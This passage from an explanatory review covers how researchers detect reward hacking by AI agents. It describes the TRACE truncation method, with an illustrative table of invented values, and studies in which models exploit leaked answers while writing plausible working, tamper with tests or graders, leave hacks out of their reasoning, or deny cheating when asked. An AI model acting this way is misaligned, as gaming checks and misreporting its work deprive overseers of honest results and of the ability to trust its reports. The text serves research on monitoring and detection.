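3. Plot the reward against the share of the reasoning kept, and measure the area under the curve.
4. Flag the response if its area is larger than the average for the same model before reinforcement learning.

With invented rewards, the calculation might look like this:

| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
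|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| Shortcut | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.88 |

Wang and colleagues trained small Qwen models on maths and coding tasks with deliberate flaws. In one maths version, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as the problem's ID number. The models learned to use this number while writing plausible working, which sometimes included an error that led to the leaked answer. The researchers tested whether a model was relying on the leak by replacing the leaked answer with a wrong one and checking whether the model then failed.

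In tests on a model with 3 billion parameters, TRACE's F1 score for spotting hacks was close to 1.0 in maths, compared with about 0.7 for a much larger model that read the reasoning. In coding, TRACE scored about 0.6, while reading the reasoning scored below 0.1. The models that read the reasoning are now old, so current ones might narrow the gap.

TRACE is less reliable on easy tasks, because a capable model may not need much reasoning to solve them honestly. An agent could probably write a correct date function with no reasoning, so an early pass wouldn't suggest a shortcut. The method also assumes that the model did not hack before training, and it can't evaluate a response that contains no reasoning. Wang and colleagues tested it on single responses, so it isn't clear how well it would work on an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls.

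### Why the findings conflict

The studies' results differ most on whether agents admit to cheating when asked. All 55 cheating agents in Ghosh's *Truthgate* experiment named their special case when asked, while AISI's models often didn't admit to cheating. The studies differ in several ways that might explain this, but no experiment has isolated the cause.

The wording of the question probably matters. Ghosh mostly asked about facts, such as what the agent had changed. AISI asked about prohibited or suspicious actions, so the agent also had to judge its own conduct. An agent that thinks an edit was justified can describe it accurately and still deny doing anything prohibited. Researchers could test this explanation by asking the same cheating agents both kinds of question.

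Whether the agent reveals the tampering also depends on whether it thinks its action is forbidden and has an acceptable alternative. Ozer and Nti's instruction to put the specification first also told agents that reporting a conflict was acceptable, and the agents reported the conflict in all but one attempt. The limits in AISI's tests may have been harder to interpret, because the task itself was to hack something.

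How much the model writes about its tampering also depends on the task. A model can copy a leaked number without writing about it, but a multi-step attack on a grader usually needs a written plan. When Wang and colleagues replaced the leaked answer with a short calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 in place of 12, the model had to work out the answer in its reasoning, and a monitor could catch it using the leak. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) makes a related distinction between studies of implicit influences on an answer, such as planted hints, and studies of explicit misbehaviour, such as reward hacking by coding agents.

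Models' reasoning on coding tasks isn't always informative, though. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes models that had learned to hack at least 59% of coding tasks. Some of them drafted the solution in their reasoning, which let a monitor spot the hack. Others wrote only short, uninformative phrases in their reasoning and put the hack directly in the output.

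Findings disagree partly because researchers can't always see a model's full reasoning. If the visible reasoning doesn't mention a cheat, the model may have written nothing about it, or its developer may have provided only a summary. Models also differ from one another. Under identical conditions, Kimi K3 explained the conflict clearly in 84% of its cheating attempts and Gemini 3.6 Flash in none, so one model's disclosure rate is a poor guide to another's.

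### What the agent's words add to a secure record

If the agent can't tamper with the tests, logs or transcript, the record shows what it did, and its reasoning can help explain why. The reasoning is most useful when honest and dishonest work look the same. For example, an agent that remembers a published fix from its training may say so in its reasoning. Reasoning can also reveal flaws that designers didn't know about, as when Baker and colleagues used flagged runs to find and fix bugs in their training tasks.

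But the agent writes both its reasoning and its report, so a grader can't take either on trust, even when nobody can alter them afterwards. A secure transcript shows only that the agent wrote "I left the tests unchanged", which could still be false. A grader has to check that claim against the record of file changes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives reasoning a similarly limited role alongside records of commands, edits and test results, and warns that monitoring doesn't turn it into "ground truth".

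An admission is much stronger evidence of tampering than silence is evidence against it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 passing runs involve tampering, that agents clearly explain it in 30% of those cases, as in Ozer and Nti's experiment, and that honest agents never confess by mistake. Then all 30 runs with an admission involve tampering, but so do 70 of the 970 runs without one, so silence lowers the probability of tampering only from 10% to 7.2%. If agents disclosed every case, as they did when Ghosh asked them, silence would lower it to zero. A grader usually doesn't know the disclosure rate for a new model, so it can count an admission against a pass but should give little credit for silence.

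Graders can learn more from the final report by asking the agent specific questions whose answers they can check against the record, such as which test files it edited and which inputs its code treats differently. If the agent says it edited no test files but the record shows an edit to the fifth test, the grader should reject the log and check the agent's other claims more closely.
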